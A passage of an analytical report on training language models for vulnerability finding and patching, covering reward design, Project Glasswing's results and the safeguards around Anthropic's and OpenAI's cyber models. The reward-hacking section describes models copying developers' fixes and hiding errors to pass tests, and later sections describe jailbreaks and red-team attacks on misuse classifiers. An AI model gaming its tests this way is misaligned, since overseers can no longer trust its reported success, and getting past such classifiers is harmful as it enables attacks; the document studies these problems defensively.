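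Partial credit works better when the rewarded steps lead towards the goal. In Du, Luu and colleagues' *Mastermind* (2026), a model earns points for milestones on the way to reproducing a flaw. The researchers train only a planner, a medium-sized open model that writes a short strategy for a different model to carry out. This takes much less computation than training on whole attempts, which can run to millions of tokens. The trained planner also improved the performance of GPT-5.5, whose parameters the researchers could not change.

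With guidance from the trained planner and up to eight tries per task, GPT-5.5 reproduced 84.5% of 200 CyberGym flaws. It reproduced 77.0% without a trained planner when it revised its strategy after each failure, and 23.5% in a single try. So repeated attempts with feedback raised the score far more than the training did. Du and colleagues also used CyberGym's comparison of patched and unpatched programs, a method Xiaomi considers too unreliable for training.

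| Study | Task | Main reward | Model trained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muzsai and colleagues | Generated cryptography challenges | Correct flag | Llama-3.1-8B | 35% to 88%, best of eight tries |
| Kong and colleagues | Expert walkthroughs, then live CTFs | Expert's command, then the flag | 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model | 3.0% to 24.2% on AutoPenBench |
| Alam and colleagues | Threat-intelligence records | Match with the official answer | Four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters | 15.8 points on average |
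| Du and colleagues | Planning how to reproduce flaws | Milestones towards the right crash | Qwen3.6-35B, as planner | 77.0% to 84.5% with GPT-5.5 |
| Lbath and colleagues | Patching | The crash stops | Gemma-4-31B | 45.5% to 57.5% on SEC-bench |

Much of what the larger Gemma model lacked before training was good working habits, so not all of these gains are in security knowledge. It left 45% of its patching attempts unfinished, mostly because it kept repeating the same command. Reinforcement learning cut the unfinished share to 35%. Lbath and colleagues then left the model unchanged and rewrote its harness, the instructions and tools around it. The new harness interrupted repeated commands and made the model state a hypothesis before each step. With this harness, the model left only 0.5% of attempts unfinished, and its success rate reached 77.7%. Reinforcement learning eventually reached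 the same success rate, but it needed 1,408 training attempts, compared with 190 for the harness method.

### Why a repair is harder to score than a crash

Running a program once is enough to prove that an input crashes it, but no finite set of tests can prove that a patch stops every input that could trigger the flaw while preserving the program's proper behaviour.

*PatchBench* measured how much agents' pass rates depend on the check used. The three best agents passed more than 97% of its tasks when the only test was the original crashing input. With several crashing inputs for each flaw, they passed 75% to 82%. They passed about half when the check also ran the project's own tests and compared the patched program's behaviour on harmless inputs with its behaviour under a carefully reviewed patch.

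A flaw in mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language, shows what the weaker checks miss. The compiler should pack a function's arguments into a list when there are too many of them, but a wrong number in its code made it skip this step in one case. Another part of the program then read an ordinary value as if it were the list, and crashed. The developers corrected the number, while an AI agent instead added a check where the crash occurred. With the agent's fix, the test input no longer caused a crash, but similar operations elsewhere still did. Some valid programs also got the wrong arguments without any error message, which may be worse for a user than a crash.

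This was a common shortcut. On 92 tasks where the developers fixed code outside the functions listed in the crash report, 64% of the patches from OpenAI's Codex changed one of the listed functions and still passed the simple test.

Even when the checks include the project's own tests, many wrong patches still pass. The agent in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) stops as soon as its patch compiles, survives the original crashing input and passes the existing tests. But in *SoK* (2026), a review of a US government contest for automated bug-fixing systems, human reviewers judged 20 of 53 patches from Claude Code and 26 of 57 from another agent to be wrong, though all had passed every automatic check. One patch stopped a crash in image software but produced the wrong colours along the edges of pictures. *CodeMechanic* (2026) reports a similar audit, in which 17 of its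 system's 51 passing patches broke something the program was supposed to do.

If the simple crash test were used as a training reward, nearly half the patches it rewarded could be wrong. The test would also be too easy for a strong model. At a 97% pass rate, at least 61% of groups of 16 attempts would consist entirely of successes, and the model would learn nothing from them.

Better checks take more work. Lbath and colleagues built a harness that also tested each patch against variants of the crashing input, looked for memory leaks and ran a collection of ordinary files through the program. *PatchBench* has 213 tasks, each with a reference patch reviewed by hand, while OSS-Fuzz can supply tens of thousands of crashes. A laboratory therefore has a practical reason to train a model to trigger flaws, even if it mainly wants one that repairs them.

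Training a model to write safe code in the first place raises the same difficulty. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) describes a reward with two parts, one for passing functional tests and one for security. The security score is 0 if a prepared attack input causes a violation and 1 otherwise. Without the functional part, a program that did nothing could score well. The attack inputs are fixed before training to save time, so the model gets the full security score if it avoids the mistakes those inputs can expose.

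Scoring a model's ability to find flaws by reading code is also difficult, because a model asked whether a piece of code contains a flaw can be right by luck. *DREA* (2026) found that 26% to 55% of the flaws its models correctly flagged came with a faulty explanation. Rewarding the right label would reinforce the faulty reasoning too.

*From SFT to RL* (2026) compares a reward for a correct yes-or-no answer with stricter rewards, where the model must name the type of flaw or have its explanation judged by a language model. *VULPO* (2025) also scores both the answer and the reasoning. Scoring explanations this way relies on a model's judgement, which Xiaomi had found inconsistent when it tried the approach on crashes. *Antares* (2026) avoids a learned judge by training the model to search a whole project for the flaw's location and scoring the search with a program. A location is much harder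 to guess than a yes or no, although finding it does not prove that the model understood the flaw.

### Reward hacking

Xiaomi's clearest examples of reward hacking come from ordinary code-repair tasks. Each task gave the model an old version of a project, a description of a bug, and tests that a correct repair should pass. In one, the bug was in pytest, a tool for testing Python programs. The model installed a newer release of pytest and read the developers' fix there. On other tasks, it downloaded the current version of a file, copied the project's latest code, or looked through old discussions for the original fix.

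The patches could pass because they followed the developers' own solutions. Training would then have reinforced looking up the answer, which doesn't help with a flaw that nobody has fixed. Cyber tasks built from known flaws have the same weakness, since a public bug report may include the file that causes the crash.

Xiaomi took its first step against cheating before reinforcement learning began. It collected examples of cheating, had the model identify the faulty reasoning and continue properly, and trained it on the corrected versions. It then cleaned the environments by removing build logs, leftover patches, caches that might hold a solution and any project history later than the bug, and by cutting off access to outside sources of the fix.

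Next, Xiaomi had a "hack agent" search for remaining ways to cheat, and it found many that the engineers had missed. The engineers closed these loopholes and reran the agent, repeating the process until it could not cheat in any environment. During training, Xiaomi kept reviewing the model's attempts, and in coding tasks it set the reward for confirmed cheating to zero before calculating the advantages.

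Resetting a copied answer's reward to zero changes the advantage of every attempt in the group. If one of the four successes in the earlier example had copied its answer, the average reward would fall from 0.25 to about 0.19. The copied attempt's advantage would drop from +0.75 to −0.19, and the advantage of each of the other three successes would rise to +0.81.

Xiaomi reports that confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training. At 25,000 attempts per step, that could still be nearly 500 cases per step, not counting any that the reviewers missed. The hack agent's final failure is also weak evidence that a more capable model would fail. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) tests whether a weaker model, given enough computing time, can find and repair the gaps that a stronger one would use. On three sets of tasks, the weaker model's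 repairs reduced how often stronger agents cheated successfully.

A model without internet access can still use what it has memorised. *PatchBench* found that on average 25% of agents' patches for public flaws closely resembled the developers' own. To make copying less useful, the researchers moved old flaws into newer versions of the software and altered the surrounding code. Training tasks could use the same method, though they would take more preparation.

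Some reward hacking is harder to recognise because the model does solve the task, but badly. Xiaomi found that models trained only to pass coding tests increasingly hid errors, loosened input checks and added code for situations that might never arise. These habits improve the odds of passing, but loose input checks also cause flaws like the one in the photo library.

To discourage them, Xiaomi added a language-model grader that compares all attempts at a task and gives more credit to better solutions. Models trained with it tended to write smaller and more precise patches. Xiaomi had rejected language models as judges of cyber tasks because their verdicts varied, but an inconsistent grader does less damage here because, unless it confirms cheating, it can only shift credit among attempts that have already passed the tests.

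## The case for training models to find and fix flaws

*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of a programme that gives its strongest model to defenders, sets out the fullest argument for building models that can find flaws. Its first premise is that banks, hospitals and power grids run on code with serious flaws that have gone unnoticed for years because only a few experts had the skill to find them. Many programs also share the same components, so one flaw can affect many of them. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, cites Heartbleed and Log4Shell, two flaws in widely reused open-source code, as examples.

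Anthropic also argues that the skill will spread whatever any one company does. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), it expected many other AI companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they could release these models without safeguards against misuse. If that is right, a laboratory that refused to build such a model would delay the danger by months and leave the flaws unfixed.

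Defenders such as software makers can use those months to search their own code before attackers have an equally good tool, and they have the authority to fix what they find. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, because they can fix flaws before new code ships. They accept that attackers could gain more in the short run if laboratories release models carelessly. Anthropic concludes that laboratories should give defenders the skill first.

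This is an argument for giving defenders a capable model early. It is a weaker argument for training models on cybersecurity, because Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack and that the skill came from general progress in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Anyone who wants laboratories to add security tasks to training has to show that this would give defenders something general progress would not. The most promising candidate is fixing flaws, which is what defenders need most and which models often do badly, as the tests of AI-written patches showed.

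### Who got the model, and on what terms

Anthropic announced the programme on 7 April 2026 with eleven launch partners: the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom; the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. Many partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. They could search their own code and open-source code, test compiled programs without seeing the source, and carry out penetration tests.

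Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Once the credits run out, participants pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) the model reads and $125 per million it writes. The company also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security, with $2.5 million going to two projects through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. It had no plans to offer Mythos Preview to the public, and it promised to report on the results within 90 days.

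In June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. In October it began moving the members into the least restricted tier of its verified access programme.

### What Mythos Preview found

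The OpenBSD flaw is the oldest that Carlini and colleagues describe, and it shows why such flaws last. When part of a transmission goes missing, the receiving computer can report which stretches arrived, so that the sender repeats only the rest. OpenBSD added this feature in 1998. When OpenBSD is the sender, it keeps a list of the gaps. The code checked that the end of a reported stretch was plausible but did not check the start, an omission that was normally harmless.

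However, a start position about two billion places away made the arithmetic overflow. The system then treated a single number as both below one limit and above another, which the programmers had good reason to think impossible. It deleted the only entry in the list, tried to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashed. A reviewer could have looked at either mistake for years without seeing any danger.

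Anthropic ran the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for under $20,000 in total. Besides the 27-year-old flaw, the runs produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be, so the total is the fair price of the search. A small company or a criminal gang could afford that.

Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000. Automated testing tools had missed a 16-year-old flaw in the software, despite executing the line behind it five million times. Although the flaw was old and subtle, Anthropic did not rate it critical because it would be hard to turn into an exploit.

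Other discoveries were more serious. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's account to complete control of the machine. In wolfSSL, a cryptography library on billions of devices, it found a flaw that let an attacker forge certificates, the digital documents used to verify a website's identity, and so make a fake bank site look genuine.

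Anthropic's estimate of how many findings are serious is based mainly on the model's own severity ratings. Outside professionals checked 198 of the model's early reports by hand. Their ratings matched the model's in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%.

A larger check went less well. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), by 22 May reviewers had assessed 1,752 open-source flaws that the model rated high or critical. About 91% were real, but the reviewers confirmed only 62% as high or critical, so they and the model gave the same rating at most 62% of the time. Maintainers appear to be stricter still. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, an article for a German site on AI, relays a comparison in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A maintainer probably knows better than the model whether ordinary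 users ever reach the faulty code.

### Results up to November 2026

Partners searching their own software found the most flaws, with more than 10,000 of high or critical severity by May. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the model's false alarm rate better than that of human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

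Anthropic now says the partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Its own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 between April and October. More than 33,000 of the total have been rated high or critical. The partner figure comes from a survey that only some partners answered, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That estimate depends on how the other partners compare with those who answered, and outsiders cannot check flaws that a company fixes quietly in its own products.

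The open-source work is easier to follow because Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard for it. Coopersmith (2026) preserved some of the first figures in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list.

| Open-source scans | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
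| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched after a report | 97 | 629 |

A candidate is any crash or suspected flaw that a Claude model produces, before anyone checks it. By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates, about a sixth of the total, and judged 94.2% of those reviewed to be real. The real ones include flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainers do not intend to fix. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without review by the outside firms.

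VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) treats these results as a failure and counts only 217 fixes. Cornelißen explains that 217 covers entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while 629 covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied. VulnCheck also takes 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people found the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. But in *About this dashboard* (2026), Anthropic defines a duplicate in the ledger as a repeat of one of its own findings.

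VulnCheck has traced 442 entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, to Anthropic's work. These make up about 0.5% of the year's entries, and attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442. This could mean that the flaws were of little use to attackers, or that maintainers fixed them in time. The count is a poor measure of what the partners found, because flaws they discovered in their own products need not be credited to Anthropic.

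Epoch AI provides better outside evidence of large-scale discovery. It counted the CVE entries of 21 well-known organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and the Linux project. In June 2026, those organisations published more than 3.5 times as many high- and critical-severity flaws as in any month before the Mythos Preview announcement. Epoch AI thinks easier discovery almost certainly explains some of the rise, though more people may also have been looking for flaws.

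### Daybreak and Google's tools

OpenAI launched a similar programme, Daybreak, in May 2026. It removes many of the filters that stop the company's models from answering security questions. In August, OpenAI added two tiers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) describes the first, Daybreak Blue, as a starting point for most defenders, who can use it to scan code, test patches and analyse malicious files. The second, Daybreak Red, is for advanced work such as deciding whether a new flaw is exploitable. It runs on GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol optimised for security tasks, including finding zero-days.

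GPT-5.6-Cyber is a more direct test of cyber training than Mythos Preview, because OpenAI deliberately specialised it. On OpenAI's own set of advanced security requests, which measures how often a model refuses, the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, Daybreak Blue 2% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95%. But on ExploitGym2, which measures skill at developing exploits, the specialised model scored only slightly higher than the ordinary one. Daybreak Red therefore seems mostly to give defenders permission to use a skill that GPT-5.6 Sol already had.

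OpenAI's engineers have used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two high-severity flaws in Chrome, which Google patched. In another internal project, they found three critical flaws in a popular database that OpenAI did not name.

In 2024 Big Sleep, an agent built by Google DeepMind and Google's Project Zero security team, found a memory flaw in SQLite, a database inside most phones and browsers, before the faulty code reached an official release. In July 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, which attackers already knew about and might soon have used. Google's threat analysts had supplied clues. Even so, the defenders closed the hole before an attack, which is close to the benefit claimed for training models to find and fix flaws.

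CodeMender, Google's repair system, had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects by October 2025, after six months of development. Google's researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it. They also used CodeMender to add automatic length checks to parts of libwebp, a real image library where attackers had exploited an overflow in 2023. With these checks, a mistake like the one in the invented photo library stops the program instead of letting the extra bytes overwrite memory, even if nobody has found the mistake yet.

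### The comparison with fuzzers

Carlini and colleagues compare language models with fuzzers. When people first ran fuzzers on a large scale, some feared that attackers would use them to find flaws faster. Attackers did, but fuzzing later became a standard part of defence through services such as OSS-Fuzz. Anthropic expects the same of language models "eventually", after a transition that may be tumultuous.

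Both technologies use computing time to produce a list of flaws, which is useful to anyone who has it. Maintainers can get more from repeated searches than outsiders can, because they can run them on every change and repair the code before anyone installs it. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, launched in October, is modeled on OSS-Fuzz. It offers open-source projects free, regular scans by Anthropic's strongest models and selects projects by similar criteria.

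The comparison with fuzzers holds only for finding flaws. A fuzzer can crash a program, but someone with rare skills still has to turn that crash into an attack. Mythos Preview can often do this too. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it one evening to find a flaw that would let an outsider run code on a machine, and had a working exploit the next morning. When fuzzers spread, a shortage of exploit writers limited how much attackers could gain from them, but defenders can no longer count on that shortage.

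A maintainer can easily check a fuzzer's finding by running the file that caused the crash. A language model can also report logic flaws that fuzzers miss, but a person has to judge those reports, which takes more work.

Anyone could also run the popular fuzzers, so small projects and independent researchers learned to defend themselves with the same tools attackers had, whereas Glasswing began with about 50 chosen organisations. The history of fuzzing therefore supports the hope that a tool for finding flaws can end up helping defenders, but offers little support for giving it to a selected group first.

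The comparison with fuzzing understates how useful models are in one respect, because a fuzzer cannot write a patch. Many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to write patches and to check new code before release. If models become reliable at repair, defenders will gain help that fuzzing never gave them.

### Finding flaws does not fix them

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, welcomed the discoveries in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* but objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched. Anthropic acknowledged the bottleneck in its May update, writing that progress used to depend on how fast people could find flaws but now depends on how fast they can verify, disclose and patch them. Some maintainers asked the company to send its reports more slowly.

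Reports can create work for the people who receive them, as they did for curl, a program that transfers data for a vast number of other programs. Cornelißen writes that its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received five "confirmed" Mythos findings in May. After hours of checking, one low-severity flaw remained. VulnCheck reports that curl later published 34 reports from OSS Scanner, whose findings go out without human review. The developers rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and had yet to decide on nine. One heavily tested project is a small sample, but the 94.2% from the outside firms' reviews clearly does not apply to unreviewed reports.

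*Nearly half of big firms shelve or close vulnerability findings* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 214 experts in which nearly half of large enterprises closed or shelved findings that nobody had verified. More findings will not help a company that already does this.

Anthropic replies that repair goes much faster when people own the code they search. Customers of Claude Security, its product for scanning code and suggesting patches, repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a publicly available model. One Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times the usual number of patches. In August, Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for groups that repair open-source software (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

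The reply is convincing for companies like Mozilla, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, which have staff to act on what they find. It is less convincing for the volunteers who maintain much of the open-source code everyone else relies on, and for whom the programme has so far produced far more reports than repairs. Better checking before a report goes out would help them. Cornelißen runs his own, much smaller AI search, which has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, 80% of them now fixed. He credits the high fix rate to checking each finding and attaching reproducible evidence before a maintainer sees it, though this also means he reports far fewer flaws.

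The objection therefore weakens the case for training more than the case for access. Defenders are short of patches and of people to check reports, but the easiest skill to score, and so to train, is triggering flaws. A laboratory that trained models mainly on that skill would add to the surplus of findings. To serve its stated purpose, cyber training has to reward good patches and accurate reports, even though they are harder to score.

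### The companies profit from the argument

Anthropic sells what it says defenders urgently need. Nearly all of its help to Glasswing partners came as credits for its own model, at prices it sets, and it promised $25 of credits for every dollar of cash. The $35 million fund also consists of credits. On its sales page for Claude Security, the company cites over 500 previously unknown flaws that its researchers' work uncovered. Customers who scan their code with Mythos 5 pay for the tokens. OpenAI has also advertised for an executive to build its cybersecurity business.

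The flaws are real, despite the seller's commercial interest in reporting them. OpenBSD's developers patched theirs, and Mozilla fixed 271 that it could have left alone had they been harmless. But that interest is a reason to be careful with claims that only the seller can check, such as the number of flaws partners found or the forecast that rivals will soon catch up. The company can also use that forecast to excuse building a dangerous skill itself. If every laboratory builds the skill because it expects the others to, their shared belief helps make the forecast come true.

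Schneier calls Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do. The evidence is mixed. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported in February that Opus 4.6, an earlier model, had found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source libraries with little prompting. Mozilla's tenfold increase points to a real improvement, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. Mythos Preview had a much clearer lead at writing exploits, but that is more a reason for alarm than a reason to buy it.

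Anthropic has a partial answer to Schneier's complaint that it withholds the details. Publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers, so Anthropic instead publishes a hash of each report, a short code computed from the text that changes if the text does. When the company later releases the report, anyone can recompute the code and compare. A match proves that Anthropic had written the report by the time it published the hash, but the maintainer still has to judge whether the flaw was worth the time.

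## The case for withholding cyber training and restricting access

Project Glasswing was already a compromise between spreading cyber skills and withholding them, since Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to chosen defenders and had no plans to offer it to the public. People who want more caution can ask a company to leave security tasks out of a model's training, train the model to be worse at them, block dangerous requests, or delay and limit the model's release. Anthropic did all four between April and November 2026, so its record gives some idea of what each can achieve.

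### Four forms of restraint

Leaving security tasks out of training limits the harm when other safeguards fail. Misuse classifiers run separately from the model, so a thief who copies its parameters can run it without them. A jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past the safeguards, gives access to whatever the model can do. Neither theft nor a jailbreak helps an attacker much if the model writes poor exploits. The company also doesn't have to guess what any user intends. But defenders lose a useful tool too, because RL environments can reward good patches as well as crashes, and a model that never practises security tasks doesn't learn from either.

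Leaving security tasks out of training may not be enough, because Mythos Preview learned to write exploits without explicit cyber training. That is the best reason for actively reducing the skill during training. This is hard to do because attack and defence draw on the same knowledge. Exploiting the photo library requires knowing that a long caption can overrun its 256 bytes, and so does writing the missing check. A thief with enough computing power could also try to train the skill back in. Xiaomi's experiment suggests that this need not take many tasks, since about 1,000 practice tasks produced a large gain in a small model.

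Blocking requests is the only one of the four measures that can treat two requests to the same model differently. The model can repair the hospital's image archive for one user and refuse to write an exploit for another. A company can also correct the classifier that blocks requests within weeks, or lift it for a user it has checked, whereas changing a model's skills requires further training. But classifiers sometimes block legitimate requests and allow harmful ones. They also protect only models that the company runs itself, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave them out.

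Delaying or limiting release makes sense because the other three measures can fail without anyone noticing at first. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but attackers will still know about any flaws they have already found with it. A delay also gives maintainers time to patch. In April 2026 they had patched almost none of the flaws Mythos Preview had found, and a public release that month would have let anyone use the model to search for the rest. However, a delay does not stop a rival from releasing a similar model, and the company's own staff may keep using the withheld model.

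### Anthropic's models from April to July 2026

Anthropic tried to reduce the cyber skill of Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, during training. It is hard to tell how well this worked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.8, reports results for several models with their safeguards switched off. Opus 4.7 reproduced 73.1% of the known flaws in CyberGym, more than the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 (65.2%) and less than Mythos Preview (83.1%). On the Firefox exercise, it produced a working exploit in 1.2% of attempts, compared with 70.8% for Mythos Preview.

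Opus 4.7 could therefore still trigger known flaws but could rarely exploit them. A successful reduction would produce roughly this result, but so would weaker general ability. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had hardly ever managed the Firefox exploits either. Telling the two explanations apart would require a comparison with a version of Opus 4.7 trained without the reduction.

Anthropic released Opus 4.8 on 28 May. In the cyber chapter of the system card, Anthropic does not say whether it left security tasks out of the model's training, but it does explain what its classifiers block. They block requests that are almost always harmful, such as writing a computer worm, and requests that have some legitimate uses but a high potential for damage, such as developing exploits. They allow work where harmless uses are common, such as detecting vulnerabilities.

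Opus 4.8's success rate on CyberGym fell from 78.8% to 1.0% when Anthropic switched on the safeguards, and with them on the model scored zero on the Firefox exercise. These are good results against people who ask openly for what they want, but a criminal would try to disguise the request. The block was also broad, because Anthropic describes detecting vulnerabilities as open to everyone, yet on CyberGym the classifiers almost always stopped the model from building an input that triggers a known flaw. A maintainer needs such an input to reproduce the flaw.

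On 9 June Anthropic released one model under two names, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Only Fable 5 has the full safeguards, and it was released to everyone. Mythos 5 went to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers through Glasswing. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 in tests where the classifiers do not trigger, and about as well as Opus 4.8 in tests where they do.

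The classifiers let Anthropic sell the model's general ability to people it would not trust with its hacking skill. But the model still has that skill, so preventing misuse depends heavily on the classifiers. Anthropic says it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards in the month before launch. It also gave Fable 5 a larger "safety margin" than any earlier model, so it knowingly blocks many requests that are probably harmless.

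A stricter classifier stops more requests from attackers but also blocks more harmless ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 1,000 security requests come from attackers. A classifier that blocks only the most suspicious requests might stop 15 of those 20, along with 10 harmless ones. One that blocks anything doubtful might stop 19, along with 200 harmless ones. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The rate was presumably much higher among security staff, since most people use the model for something other than security.

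The safeguards had their first public test within days, when researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government gave its approval on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then gave the same problems to less capable models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the demonstration code.

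On that evidence, the Amazon researchers had reached only the safety margin, not the more dangerous skill it protects. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison, since most of the models used were on sale to the public. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding work more often. The company thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, but a classifier can make an attack slower and more expensive.

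Claude Opus 5 followed on 24 July. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model states that the company did not deliberately train it on cybersecurity tasks and that any skill at them probably came from general improvement. SecurityWeek describes this as avoiding training on offensive tasks, but Anthropic's wording covers all security tasks. If that wording is accurate, Opus 5 was not deliberately trained to repair flaws either.

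Opus 5 found flaws almost as well as Mythos 5 but turned far fewer of them into working exploits, a combination defenders might well choose. Anthropic did not rely on that combination and gave Opus 5 nearly the same safeguards as Fable 5, because Opus 5's skill approached that of Mythos 5 in some tests. Anthropic gives the same account of where Claude Sonnet 5's cyber skill came from as it does for Opus 5, but it had given Sonnet 5 the lighter safeguards of Opus 4.7 and 4.8 because that model was much less capable. Anthropic therefore sets its restrictions by what a model can do in tests, regardless of what went into its training.

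### What Opus 5 allows and blocks

| Request from an ordinary user | Claude Fable 5, July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing a known flaw, reading logs, responding to an intrusion | Allowed, with some false alarms | Allowed, with fewer false alarms |
| Finding flaws in source code | Blocked for flaws that other models cannot find, and often for others | Allowed |
| Finding flaws in a compiled program | Blocked | Blocked |
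| Penetration testing, writing exploits | Blocked | Blocked |
| Ransomware, sabotage of power or water supplies | Blocked | Blocked |

A small detector called a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activity as it works. If the probe flags an exchange, a separate language model reviews it, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block the exchange. Anthropic trained these classifiers on examples of harmful exchanges and on attacks that its own automated testers generated. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because those could enable large-scale abuse.

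The new restrictions distinguish between source code and compiled programs. Programmers write source code, and a compiler turns it into machine instructions that people can run but not easily read. Anthropic reasons that whoever has the source code is usually trying to improve it, while someone searching a compiled program for bugs is more often an attacker without access to the source. Finding bugs is also a normal part of writing software, so blocking it for everyone would leave more flaws in new code.

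Blocking AI models from searching compiled programs for vulnerabilities works well for commercial software whose makers keep the source code private. It does much less for open-source software, since an attacker can download the source of Linux or FFmpeg as easily as a maintainer can. It also blocks some defenders. A hospital that wants to check a scanner it has bought, for example, will often have only the compiled program. Anthropic blocks these searches even though it accepts that people sometimes have innocent reasons for them.

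Anthropic blocks requests for penetration tests and exploits because such requests seldom show whether the system's owner gave permission. In its explanation of Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic calls this a temporary position until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. Anthropic is stricter about activities that help attackers far more than defenders. It includes techniques for evading security software in this category, even though defenders use them regularly, because the potential for harm is so high.

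Anthropic also tries to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other companies' widely available models would miss, but it sees a benefit in letting the model find and fix the rest. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that led a model to discover the Log4Shell flaw would have been serious in December 2021 but would not matter today, because the flaw is public and every scanner detects it.

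This is a sensible way to measure what an attacker gains, but it makes one company's restrictions depend on everyone else's. If a careless rival releases a model that finds harder flaws, the same rule means Anthropic should let Fable 5 find them too. The company also has to keep testing its competitors' models to know what to restrict in its own.

Anthropic tested Opus 5's safeguards with an automated attacker, an unrestricted language model that could call Opus 5 up to 400 times, see which requests were blocked, and go back to try something else. The tasks included building ransomware and stealing data. A program checked whether each attack had worked, and very few had. Outside testers had similar results. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours and completed one task, with prompts that Anthropic doesn't expect to work on other tasks. 10a Labs completed none in about 16 hours, and an automated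 attacker from Gray Swan failed on every task after 150 attempts at each.

On this evidence, a casual user is unlikely to get past the classifiers. The evidence is weaker for a government or a criminal gang, which could spend thousands of hours trying. The tests used harmful tasks, so they do not measure how often the safeguards obstruct ordinary work. To measure that, Anthropic took real security-related sessions from earlier models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Opus 5 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 did, but its remaining mistakes still obstruct legitimate users.

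### Verified access

Verified access is the strongest answer to the complaint that blocking hurts defenders, because a company can relax its rules for people it has checked and keep them strict for everyone else.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Daybreak both restrict access in steps. With Opus 5, approved users can research and verify vulnerabilities or take part in bug bounties, in which software owners pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Enterprise customers can apply separately to use it for penetration testing. On 9 November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again as one model under two sets of safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations with beneficial security work to apply through the programme for access to Mythos, which began as a model for a few chosen partners.

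| | Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI, Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Entry level | Individual researchers can apply; covers checking and validating flaws | Most defenders; covers scanning code, testing patches and analysing malicious files |
| Higher level | Organisations only; covers exploit development | Advanced work, such as deciding whether a new flaw is exploitable |
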